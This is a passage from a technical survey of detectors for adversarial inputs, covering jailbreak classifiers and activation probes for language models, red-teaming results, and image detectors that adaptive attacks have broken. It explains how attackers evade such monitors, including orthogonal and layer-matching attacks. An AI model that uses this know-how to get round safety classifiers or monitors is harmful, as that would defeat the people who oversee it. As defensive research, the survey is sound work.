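| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The clearest gain is in computation. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, compared with 23.7% for the first published system. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% published for the first system. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the systems that use more computation refused less.

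The security results are harder to compare. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. If the system had been exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two language-model classifiers, 198,000 independent attempts would still have yielded at most one such vulnerability about 48% of the time. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would be about 12%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns. The results therefore give no sign that the final system is weaker than the earlier ones, but they don't establish that it is stronger.

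Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on all eight questions, for the final system. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the cascade of two language-model classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read only the prompt and use activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training set has just 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns.

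Training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues looked for a way of pooling that would work on long prompts after training only on short ones. Their chosen probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, which produces a score $s_j$ and a weight $a_j$ for how much the token should count. It then takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens:

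$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

An ordinary attention probe uses the same kind of weights but averages over the whole prompt. The table compares these probes with linear ones and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
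|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention, whole prompt | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Attention, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

Averaging over a whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, as in the worked example, and attention weights alone didn't prevent this. The moving average caught the long attacks but flagged more than one in eight ordinary long prompts. Only the windowed probe caught the long attacks while flagging few ordinary long prompts.

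The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks from an automated red-teaming system, compared with 14% and 21% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the probe flagged 7% of short, harmless questions about security, while Flash flagged 14%.

The probe and Flash can be combined in a cascade with two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to Flash. This can have a lower error than Flash alone at about 1/50 of the cost. The error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the exact ranking may not hold. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed Google's deployment of probes on Gemini, but their figures come from test sets, not live traffic.

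Anthropic argues that a model's activations are harder to manipulate than its output. But attackers who optimise against probes can lower detection, and Kramár and colleagues say their own techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Linear and non-linear probes

The Gemini results may overstate the advantage of non-linear probes over linear ones. On public tasks such as sorting news by topic, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for ordinary logistic regression from earlier work and 0.975 for their own attention probe. They attribute their linear probe's low score to a training procedure tuned for much larger probes. The same procedure may also have held back the linear probes on Gemini.

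Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, offer a cleaner comparison. They give every probe the same averaged activations $z$ and the same data, a public collection of about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts called WildGuardMix. Their own design adds powers up to the fifth to a linear probe:

$$s(z) = w_0 + w \cdot z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r} \cdot z)^k$$

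Each added term is a polynomial kernel of degree $k$, with no constant, between the input and a learned vector $u_{k,r}$. The score therefore has nearly the same form as a polynomial-kernel SVM's score, with 64 learned vectors per degree in place of the support vectors. With 4,096 activations, computing it takes about a million multiplications, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe and 20 million for an SVM with 5,000 support vectors. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five training runs.

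| Language model | Linear | Small neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe, which can learn a curved boundary, beat the linear probe on all four models, but by at most 1.35 points. Both scored 9 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation prompts taken from the training collection, so changing the prompts affected scores far more than changing the probe.

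A polynomial probe does have the practical advantage that it can skip its higher-degree terms when a prompt is easy to classify. Oldfield and colleagues train one degree at a time and keep the lower degrees fixed, so the linear part still works on its own. Computing the higher-degree terms only for uncertain prompts often matched the full polynomial's performance while using, on average, only slightly more parameters per prompt than a linear probe.

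Some designers choose an RBF kernel instead. *AlignTree* (2025) justifies this choice with evidence that the boundary between harmful and harmless prompts may be curved. It trains an RBF SVM for each of eight token positions in every layer, which makes 256 SVMs for a 32-layer model, and keeps the 16 most accurate. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) uses an RBF SVM on the last token's activations. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) compares linear and RBF SVMs directly, but on only 240 prompts for one model and 400 for another, too few to reliably detect a difference of about a percentage point.

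A more flexible classifier can also fail on unfamiliar prompts. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), a linear SVM, logistic regression and boosted decision trees all had an AUC of about 0.98 on prompts like those in training. On Japanese prompts, the AUC fell to between 0.01 and 0.08 for the linear classifiers and to 0.228 for the trees, all far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### New prompts and updated models

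A probe may partly learn the style of its training data. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a probe that separated harmful from harmless prompts in one benchmark with an AUC of 0.933. The same probe separated two collections of harmless text with an AUC of 0.792, though a probe for harmfulness should not distinguish them. A threshold meant to block 1% of general instructions blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts.

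A prompt's wording can cause similar mistakes. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, which might include a question about killing a computer process. Results also vary between benchmarks. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 99% on one benchmark and 83% and 84% on two others. A designer can check for this variation by testing probes on whole datasets left out of training, as *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) does.

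Companies update their models often, and each update can change the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* applied probes trained on base models from four families to a reasoning model and a chat model derived from each. The AUC stayed about the same, although the direction that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned by up to 35 degrees. The cosine of 35 degrees is 0.82, so a probe that keeps the old direction still detects most of the difference.

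A model update can make a probe's old threshold unreliable even if the AUC stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve and the threshold flags 1% of them. An update that raises every score, harmful or harmless, by one standard deviation leaves the AUC unchanged but increases false alarms to about 9%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that checks on ranking missed most of the updates that caused such damage. It detected most of them by running a trusted set of harmless prompts through the updated model and estimating the false positive rate at the threshold in use. Fine-tuning aimed at safety moved the false positive rate more than general fine-tuning of the same strength.

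## What the detectors have in common, and the limit on robust detection

Most add-on detectors do well against attackers who don't know about them, but either fail against attackers who adapt or have not been tested against them. The table lists the main detectors for images and audio. Its figures come from different datasets, networks and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. A dash marks a missing figure.

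| Detector | Features | Classifier | Trained on attacks? | Unaware attackers | Adaptive attackers | Strongest attacker tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio comparison | Agreement between speech recognisers | SVM, cubic kernel | Yes | 99.9% accuracy | – | Unaware |
| Li and Li's cascade | Statistics of convolutional layers | Linear SVMs | Yes | 83% to 91% accuracy | – | Unaware |
| SafetyNet | Quantised late activations | RBF SVM | Yes | 89% caught, 13% false alarms (SceneProof) | 98 of 100 attacks passed | Sees all scores, not parameters |
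| Metzen's subnetwork | One layer's activations | Neural network | Yes | 81% caught, 28% false alarms | Evaded with 34% more distortion | Perfect knowledge |
| Density and dropout | Last hidden layer, random variation | Logistic regression | Yes | AUC 0.855 | Dropout score evaded 98% of the time | Perfect knowledge |
| LID | Distances to neighbours, all layers | Logistic regression | Yes | AUC 0.989 on C&W | 97% passed | Aware, but attacks only the network |
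| Mahalanobis | Distance to class means | Logistic regression | Yes | AUC about 0.85 on C&W | All passed, at large distortion | Perfect knowledge |
| ENAD | LID, Mahalanobis and one-class SVM scores | Logistic regression | Yes | AUC 0.915 on C&W | – | Unaware |
| Class scores | All logits | RBF SVM | Yes | 90% to 94% accuracy on C&W | – | Unaware |
| Krawtchouk | Image frequencies | SVM | Yes | 81% to 99% accuracy | – | Unaware |
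| AdvScan | Power traces | t-test | No | 40 misses in 318,400 tests | None passed | Weakens standard attacks |
| Surrogates | Late activations | SVMs and others | For tuning only | 85% of C&W caught, 5% false alarms | 51% to 72% caught | Limited knowledge |
| Deep neural rejection | Three layers' activations | RBF SVMs | No | 27% caught, 10% false alarms | 3% robust accuracy | Perfect knowledge |
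| RADAR | Pixels | Neural network | Yes, adaptive ones | AUC 1.00 on PGD | At most 17% passed | Perfect knowledge |
| "Learning to Verify" | Pixels | Neural network | Yes, adaptive ones | – | 57% of PGD attacks passed | Perfect knowledge |

RADAR, the method from *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, is the only detector here that stopped most attacks from someone with perfect knowledge. That result is doubtful because the attack did worse as its budget grew, which suggests the search was stalling.

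### Kernel, features and training attacks

The classifier column doesn't isolate the effect of the kernel, because almost everything else also changes from row to row. No published test of image detectors appears to vary only the SVM's kernel. The nearest is Oldfield and colleagues' test of probes on language models, where the polynomial probe beat the linear one only slightly. RBF kernels helped make SafetyNet and deep neural rejection look stronger than they were, because the flat scores these kernels produce hindered the attacker's search.

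The evidence on features is better because the ENAD experiments compared several scores on the same networks and attacks. On C&W examples for CIFAR-10, the one-class SVM's AUC was about nine points higher than LID's.

Changing the attacks used in training has had the largest effects. Grosse and colleagues' network missed most JSMA examples when trained only on FGSM, and "Learning to Verify" was useless against adaptive attacks without its adaptive training. Both comparisons kept the basic design fixed, so their differences are easier to interpret than those between rows of the table.

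### Eight detectors under the same conditions

The broadest side-by-side test is the 2021 review by Aldahdooh and colleagues. They ran eight detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, which contains 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. The protected networks were 98.7% accurate on MNIST, 89.1% on CIFAR-10, 95.0% on SVHN and about 65% on Tiny ImageNet. None of the attackers knew about the detectors, and the detection rates count only attacks that fooled the network.

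Five of the detectors appeared earlier: density with dropout, LID, Feature Squeezing, MagNet and deep neural rejection. The other three work as follows.

- NSS (natural scene statistics) computes 18 statistics of how pixels vary around their local average, and passes them to an SVM trained on clean images and PGD examples.
- SFAD (selective and feature-based adversarial detection) trains extra classifiers on the network's late layers. It flags an image if they are unsure or disagree with the network. Aldahdooh and colleagues designed it themselves.
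- NIC (neural-network invariant checking) fits one-class SVMs to each layer's activations and to the way predictions change between neighbouring layers. A final one-class SVM combines their scores.

The next table gives average detection rates over 17 to 19 attack settings per dataset. The attacker has full access to the network in all of them. False positive rates are in brackets.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny ImageNet |
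|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 53% (2.3%) | 46% (3.9%) | 49% (8.6%) | 31% (1.9%) |
| LID | 76% (1.2%) | 67% (10.0%) | 59% (10.8%) | 46% (8.1%) |
| NSS | 77% (0%) | 48% (6.6%) | 54% (0.5%) | 45% (21.9%) |
| Feature Squeezing | 95% (5.3%) | 44% (5.1%) | 35% (5.1%) | 29% (5.3%) |
| MagNet | 79% (0.2%) | 10% (0.8%) | 40% (0.5%) | 1% (0.9%) |
| Deep neural rejection | 67% (10.0%) | 27% (10.0%) | 34% (10.0%) | – |
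| SFAD | 90% (10.8%) | 52% (10.9%) | 50% (11.0%) | 35% (16.4%) |
| NIC | 99.8% (10.1%) | 79% (10.1%) | 86% (10.0%) | 100% (10.1%) |

NIC comes first on every dataset, but the detectors ran at very different false positive rates. On MNIST, Feature Squeezing caught 95% of attacks with half as many false positives as NIC, and MagNet caught 79% with a fiftieth as many. At a common rate of 1%, the order might well change. It is also odd that NIC caught every attack on Tiny ImageNet but missed a fifth on the much easier CIFAR-10. A difference in how the clean and attacked images were prepared could explain this, so the Tiny ImageNet result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

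Some detectors did worse than random flagging in individual tests, which some averages don't show. On Tiny ImageNet, NSS flagged 22% of clean images and only 20% of the images from one version of PGD. Deep neural rejection flagged 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 4% of BIM examples with a perturbation budget of 8/255. LID and the density detector sometimes labelled every Tiny ImageNet input clean.

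NIC and deep neural rejection both apply SVMs to inner activations, but on CIFAR-10 NIC caught 79% of attacks and deep neural rejection caught 27% at the same false positive rate. Detection therefore depends much more on how the designer uses the SVM, and on which features, than on the choice of an SVM.

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tried attacks that only query the network. These included HopSkipJump, which estimates the direction of the class boundary from the network's predictions, and simple rotations and shifts of the image. SFAD was best on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, catching 93% and 95% on average. NIC was best on Tiny ImageNet and narrowly ahead on MNIST, but caught only 58% on CIFAR-10.

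The most revealing test used attacks transferred from a different network. For PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels, LID's detection rate fell from 94% to 3% and the density detector's from 92% to 2%, so an attacker who knew less about the network was far harder to catch. One explanation is that a direct attack pushes the image deep into the wrong class, which leaves unusual activations, while a transferred one lands closer to the boundary. Feature Squeezing, which detects unstable predictions, fits this explanation because its detection rate rose from 8% to 46%. But LID and the density detector had also been trained on examples of each direct attack, so the transferred images differed more from their training data.

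Good detection could also require a lot of computation. For this reason, Aldahdooh and colleagues left NIC out of the transfer tests and deep neural rejection out of the Tiny ImageNet tests. They concluded that most of the detectors did not handle unfamiliar attacks. Their comparison is now five years old and covers no later detectors.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier, though perhaps one too slow to be practical. This is a more general reason to doubt robust detection than the failures so far, which might only mean that nobody has found the right features yet.

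We can treat the network and its detector as a single system $f$ that either outputs a class or rejects the input, written $\bot$. The system is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on an image $x$ of class $y$ if $f(x) = y$ and, for every $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$, $f(\hat x)$ is either $y$ or $\bot$. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything.

Now build a classifier $h$ that never rejects. Given an input $\hat x$, it does the following.

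1. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, give the same answer as $f$.
2. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, search for any point $x'$ within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ that $f$ accepts, and answer $f(x')$.
3. If there is no such point, guess.

Suppose $f$ is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on $x$, and an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$ to $\hat x$. If $f$ accepts $\hat x$, its answer is $y$, because $\hat x$ is well within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If $f$ rejects $\hat x$, the search can't come back empty, because $x$ itself lies within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $f$ accepts it. The search may find some other point $x'$ instead. But the triangle inequality gives

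$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon,$$

so $x'$ is also within the distance at which $f$ never accepts a wrong answer. Since $f$ accepts $x'$, its answer must be $y$. The classifier $h$ is therefore correct on every input within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$.

Suppose $\epsilon = 8/255$ and one colour value in a clean image of a cat is 100. An attacker with half that budget can raise the value to 104. If the detector rejects the attacked image, the classifier searches all images whose colour values are within 4 levels of the attacked image's, so this value ranges from 100 to 108. These images include the original, and all differ from it by at most 8 levels, so any that a robust detector accepts must get the label "cat". If the detector is robust on 80% of images at 8 levels, the classifier is robust on at least 80% at 4 levels.

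The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a receiver can detect errors at about twice the distance at which it can correct them. For example, if a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group but can correct only one.

Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a system that robustly detects attacks at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently classified point within $\epsilon/2$. If this system accepted an attacked image $\hat x$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and gave it a wrong label, everything within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ would have that wrong label, including the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat x$. But the midpoint is also within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, where the classifier is always right, so this is impossible. The rejections may reduce accuracy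 on clean images to as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Why good detectors remain possible

The search in the second step may be infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if each can change by up to 4 levels either way, there are about $10^{2931}$ candidate images. Gradient descent might quickly find one that the detector accepts, but this isn't guaranteed for a deep network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist even if every robust classifier built from it would be too slow to use. Such a detector would still imply that a robust classifier exists, which seems plausible because people seem to recognise slightly altered images without difficulty.

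Tramèr's case for scepticism also rests on the empirical claim that more computation doesn't seem to improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. This suggests a shortage of data, and the constructed classifier needs no data beyond what the detector used, only more computing time per input. If extra computing time can't improve robustness, a very robust detector is as surprising as a very robust classifier. Tramèr says he doesn't know whether it can.

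Robustness here requires that no evasive image exists within the budget, whether or not an attacker can find it. A detector that only blocks the attacker's search, as SafetyNet does with its quantised codes, isn't robust, so the theorem doesn't turn it into a robust classifier.

The proof also doesn't cover every kind of attack, because it needs a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels that a sticker covers, doesn't obey it. There is no agreed measure of distance between a jailbreak prompt and a harmless one, so the result doesn't directly apply to probes for language models.

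### Checking a published claim

The theorem is a useful check on detectors that look too good. For example, Tramèr uses the Mahalanobis detector's published error rates on CIFAR-10 to calculate a robust accuracy of at least 81% with a budget of 20 levels. He subtracts the network's ordinary error, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks from 100%. If anything, this understates the robustness claimed for the detector. If the claim is right, the theorem implies that a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy exists at a budget of 10 levels.

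The best CIFAR-10 classifier listed in the later edition of *RobustBench* (2020) had a robust accuracy of 65.87% at 8 levels. Its accuracy at 10 levels can't be higher, because a larger budget gives the attacker more options. The detector would therefore imply a classifier at least 15 percentage points better than the best one listed. In Tramèr's comparison, the best classifier had a robust accuracy of 59% at 10 levels. Both figures are from 2021, so a designer checking a new detector should use the current leaderboard.

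The Mahalanobis detector's published figures probably overstate how well it would do against the worst attack, since they come from attackers who ignored the detector. The only alternative is that the detector was an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, which is far less likely. Its designers didn't claim to have measured the worst case. Tramèr treats results on fixed attacks as an estimate of it, and the check shows that this estimate is poor.

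He applied the same test to 14 detectors, and 12 implied classifiers much better than the best known at the time. These are the results for some of the detectors covered above.

| Detector | Budget | Implied robust accuracy at half the budget | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, MNIST | 0.5 (L-infinity) | 98% | 94% |
| LID, MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | 99% | 72% |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 (L2) | 90% | 66% |
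| Density and dropout, CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L-infinity) | 81% | 59% |

The most extreme case is a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, which reportedly missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on MNIST with an L2 budget of 8.9. That budget exceeds the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could usually replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector should flag.

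Passing the check is weak evidence that a detector is robust. "The Odds are Odd", a statistical detector from 2019, implied 66% robust accuracy when the best classifier had 79%, so its figures looked plausible, but it was among the defences broken in a 2020 retest.

Results for certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of their robustness, fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 4 levels and 33% at 8 levels. A certified detector was provably robust on 37% at 8 levels and 32% at 16 levels. The option to reject may therefore let a defence withstand roughly twice the budget with similar robustness. Two comparisons are weak evidence, though, and Tramèr points out that extra computation can help with certification.

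### The retests of 2020 and 2021

In 2017, almost no new defences came with any kind of adaptive test, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* attacked thirteen recent defences, several of them detectors, and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below what had been claimed. Most added no robustness. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

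The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. One attack that worked against many detectors took a clean image from another class and altered the attacked image until its activations at an inner layer matched the clean image's.

The paper also points out that some attacks minimise a function whose lowest point isn't a successful attack, which no amount of computation can fix. Adding the classifier's loss and the detector's loss can create this problem. Suppose the classifier's term $L$ is negative when the image fools the network, and the detector's term $g$ is negative when the image passes. The attack minimises $L + \lambda g$, and the budget allows three images.

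| Image | $L$ | $g$ | Sum with $\lambda = 0.5$ | Sum with $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: passes, but doesn't fool the network | 1 | −5 | −1.5 | −9 |
| B: succeeds at both | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| C: fools the network, but is detected | −3 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

With $\lambda = 0.5$ the attack returns C, and with $\lambda = 2$ it returns A. No weight makes it return B, because B has a lower sum than A only if $\lambda$ is below 1/3, and a lower sum than C only if $\lambda$ is above 1. A tester who tried every possible weight, with a perfect search each time, would conclude that the detector had resisted the attack. Minimising the larger of the two terms finds B, since the maxima are 1 for A, −0.5 for B and 2 for C.

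Bryniarski and colleagues explain why detectors bring this difficulty back. An attacker who only has to fool a classifier can fix the budget and optimize the loss alone. A detector adds a second goal that is just as irregular as the first, and attackers usually combine the two in a weighted sum.

They retested four detectors from 2019 to 2021 with their orthogonal attack and the simpler attack that works on one goal at a time. Two of the detectors read activations. A third compares the network with a twin that works on a wavelet transform of the image, and the fourth uses statistics of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The table shows the attacks' success rates with pixel changes of at most 0.01 (about 2.5 levels out of 255) and a 5% false positive rate for the detectors.

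| Detector | Originally reported | Orthogonal attack | One goal at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 37% | 83% |
| Wavelet twin | at most 9% | 93% | 91% |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3% | 99% | – |

At 8 levels, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Even with the false positive rate raised to 50%, which would make any detector useless in practice, the better attack on each detector succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time.

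Against Dense Layer Analysis, the orthogonal attack did less than half as well as the simpler attack at the smaller budget, even though it is more sophisticated. Somebody who ran only the orthogonal attack might have called the detector fairly robust. The papers on both retests advise against applying any single attack blindly.

For the detector in the last row, Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a small neural network and approximated the pixel counts with a smooth function so that gradients could pass through. Their result is evidence against using the pixel statistics as features, and somewhat weaker evidence against the original detector.

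### Attackers who know less or can do less

Defenders can reasonably reply that few real attackers have perfect knowledge. An owner can keep the detector's parameters secret, limit queries, and hope the extra work deters attackers.

The evidence that secrecy helps is mixed. Hiding the extra-class detector's parameters barely hindered Carlini and Wagner. The surrogates did better on CIFAR-10, where two of their three rules still caught about 70% of limited-knowledge attacks, though the attack's search was fairly weak. Some designers also add randomness. One version of RAID, a detector that uses the activations of individual units, trains a pool of detectors on random sets of units and picks one for each input. An attacker could try to fool the whole pool on average, which is how attackers defeated dropout uncertainty.

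Query limits have a sounder logic, because attacks that work by trial and error send many inputs and a detector can check each one. Suppose a service closes an account after more than five alarms in 100 queries. If the detector has a 1% false positive rate and its errors are independent, an honest user has about a 0.05% chance of losing the account. An attacker whose queries raise an alarm 20% of the time would almost certainly lose theirs. A detector far too weak to judge single images could therefore still help identify attackers.

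Attacks of this kind can need many queries. The search against the surrogates, for example, averaged 10,000 on MNIST. But nobody appears to have tested any of the detectors in the first table under a query limit. A limit also would not stop an attacker who prepares the image on a substitute model and submits it once.

Evading a detector usually requires little added distortion. Carlini and Wagner judged that, of the ten detectors they tested, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The attacks also need little computing time. Bryniarski and colleagues' attacks took a few minutes on CIFAR-10 and a few hours on ImageNet, using a single graphics card. Expertise is a bigger obstacle, because someone has to study each new defence and adapt the attack to it. That work falls mainly on the first attacker, since others can reuse published code. Bryniarski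 and colleagues released theirs, and their method changes only a few lines of a standard attack.

A detector can also help against people who run an off-the-shelf attack at full strength. Lorenz and colleagues' simple detector did well against AutoAttack at 8 levels, though not against C&W or DeepFool. They also found that gradient attacks became easier to detect as images got larger. But most of Aldahdooh and colleagues' detectors did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on smaller images, so the benefit of higher resolution probably depends on the detector.

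Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest pairing a detector with an adversarially trained network. Fooling such a network takes a larger change to the input, and many detectors catch larger changes more easily. An attacker who adapts to the pair still has to fool both, which may take more distortion than fooling either alone. But Tramèr's theorem also applies to the pair. If the pair were robust at 8 levels on 90% of images, one could in principle build a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4 levels. The best such classifier Tramèr knew of without extra training data had about 79%.
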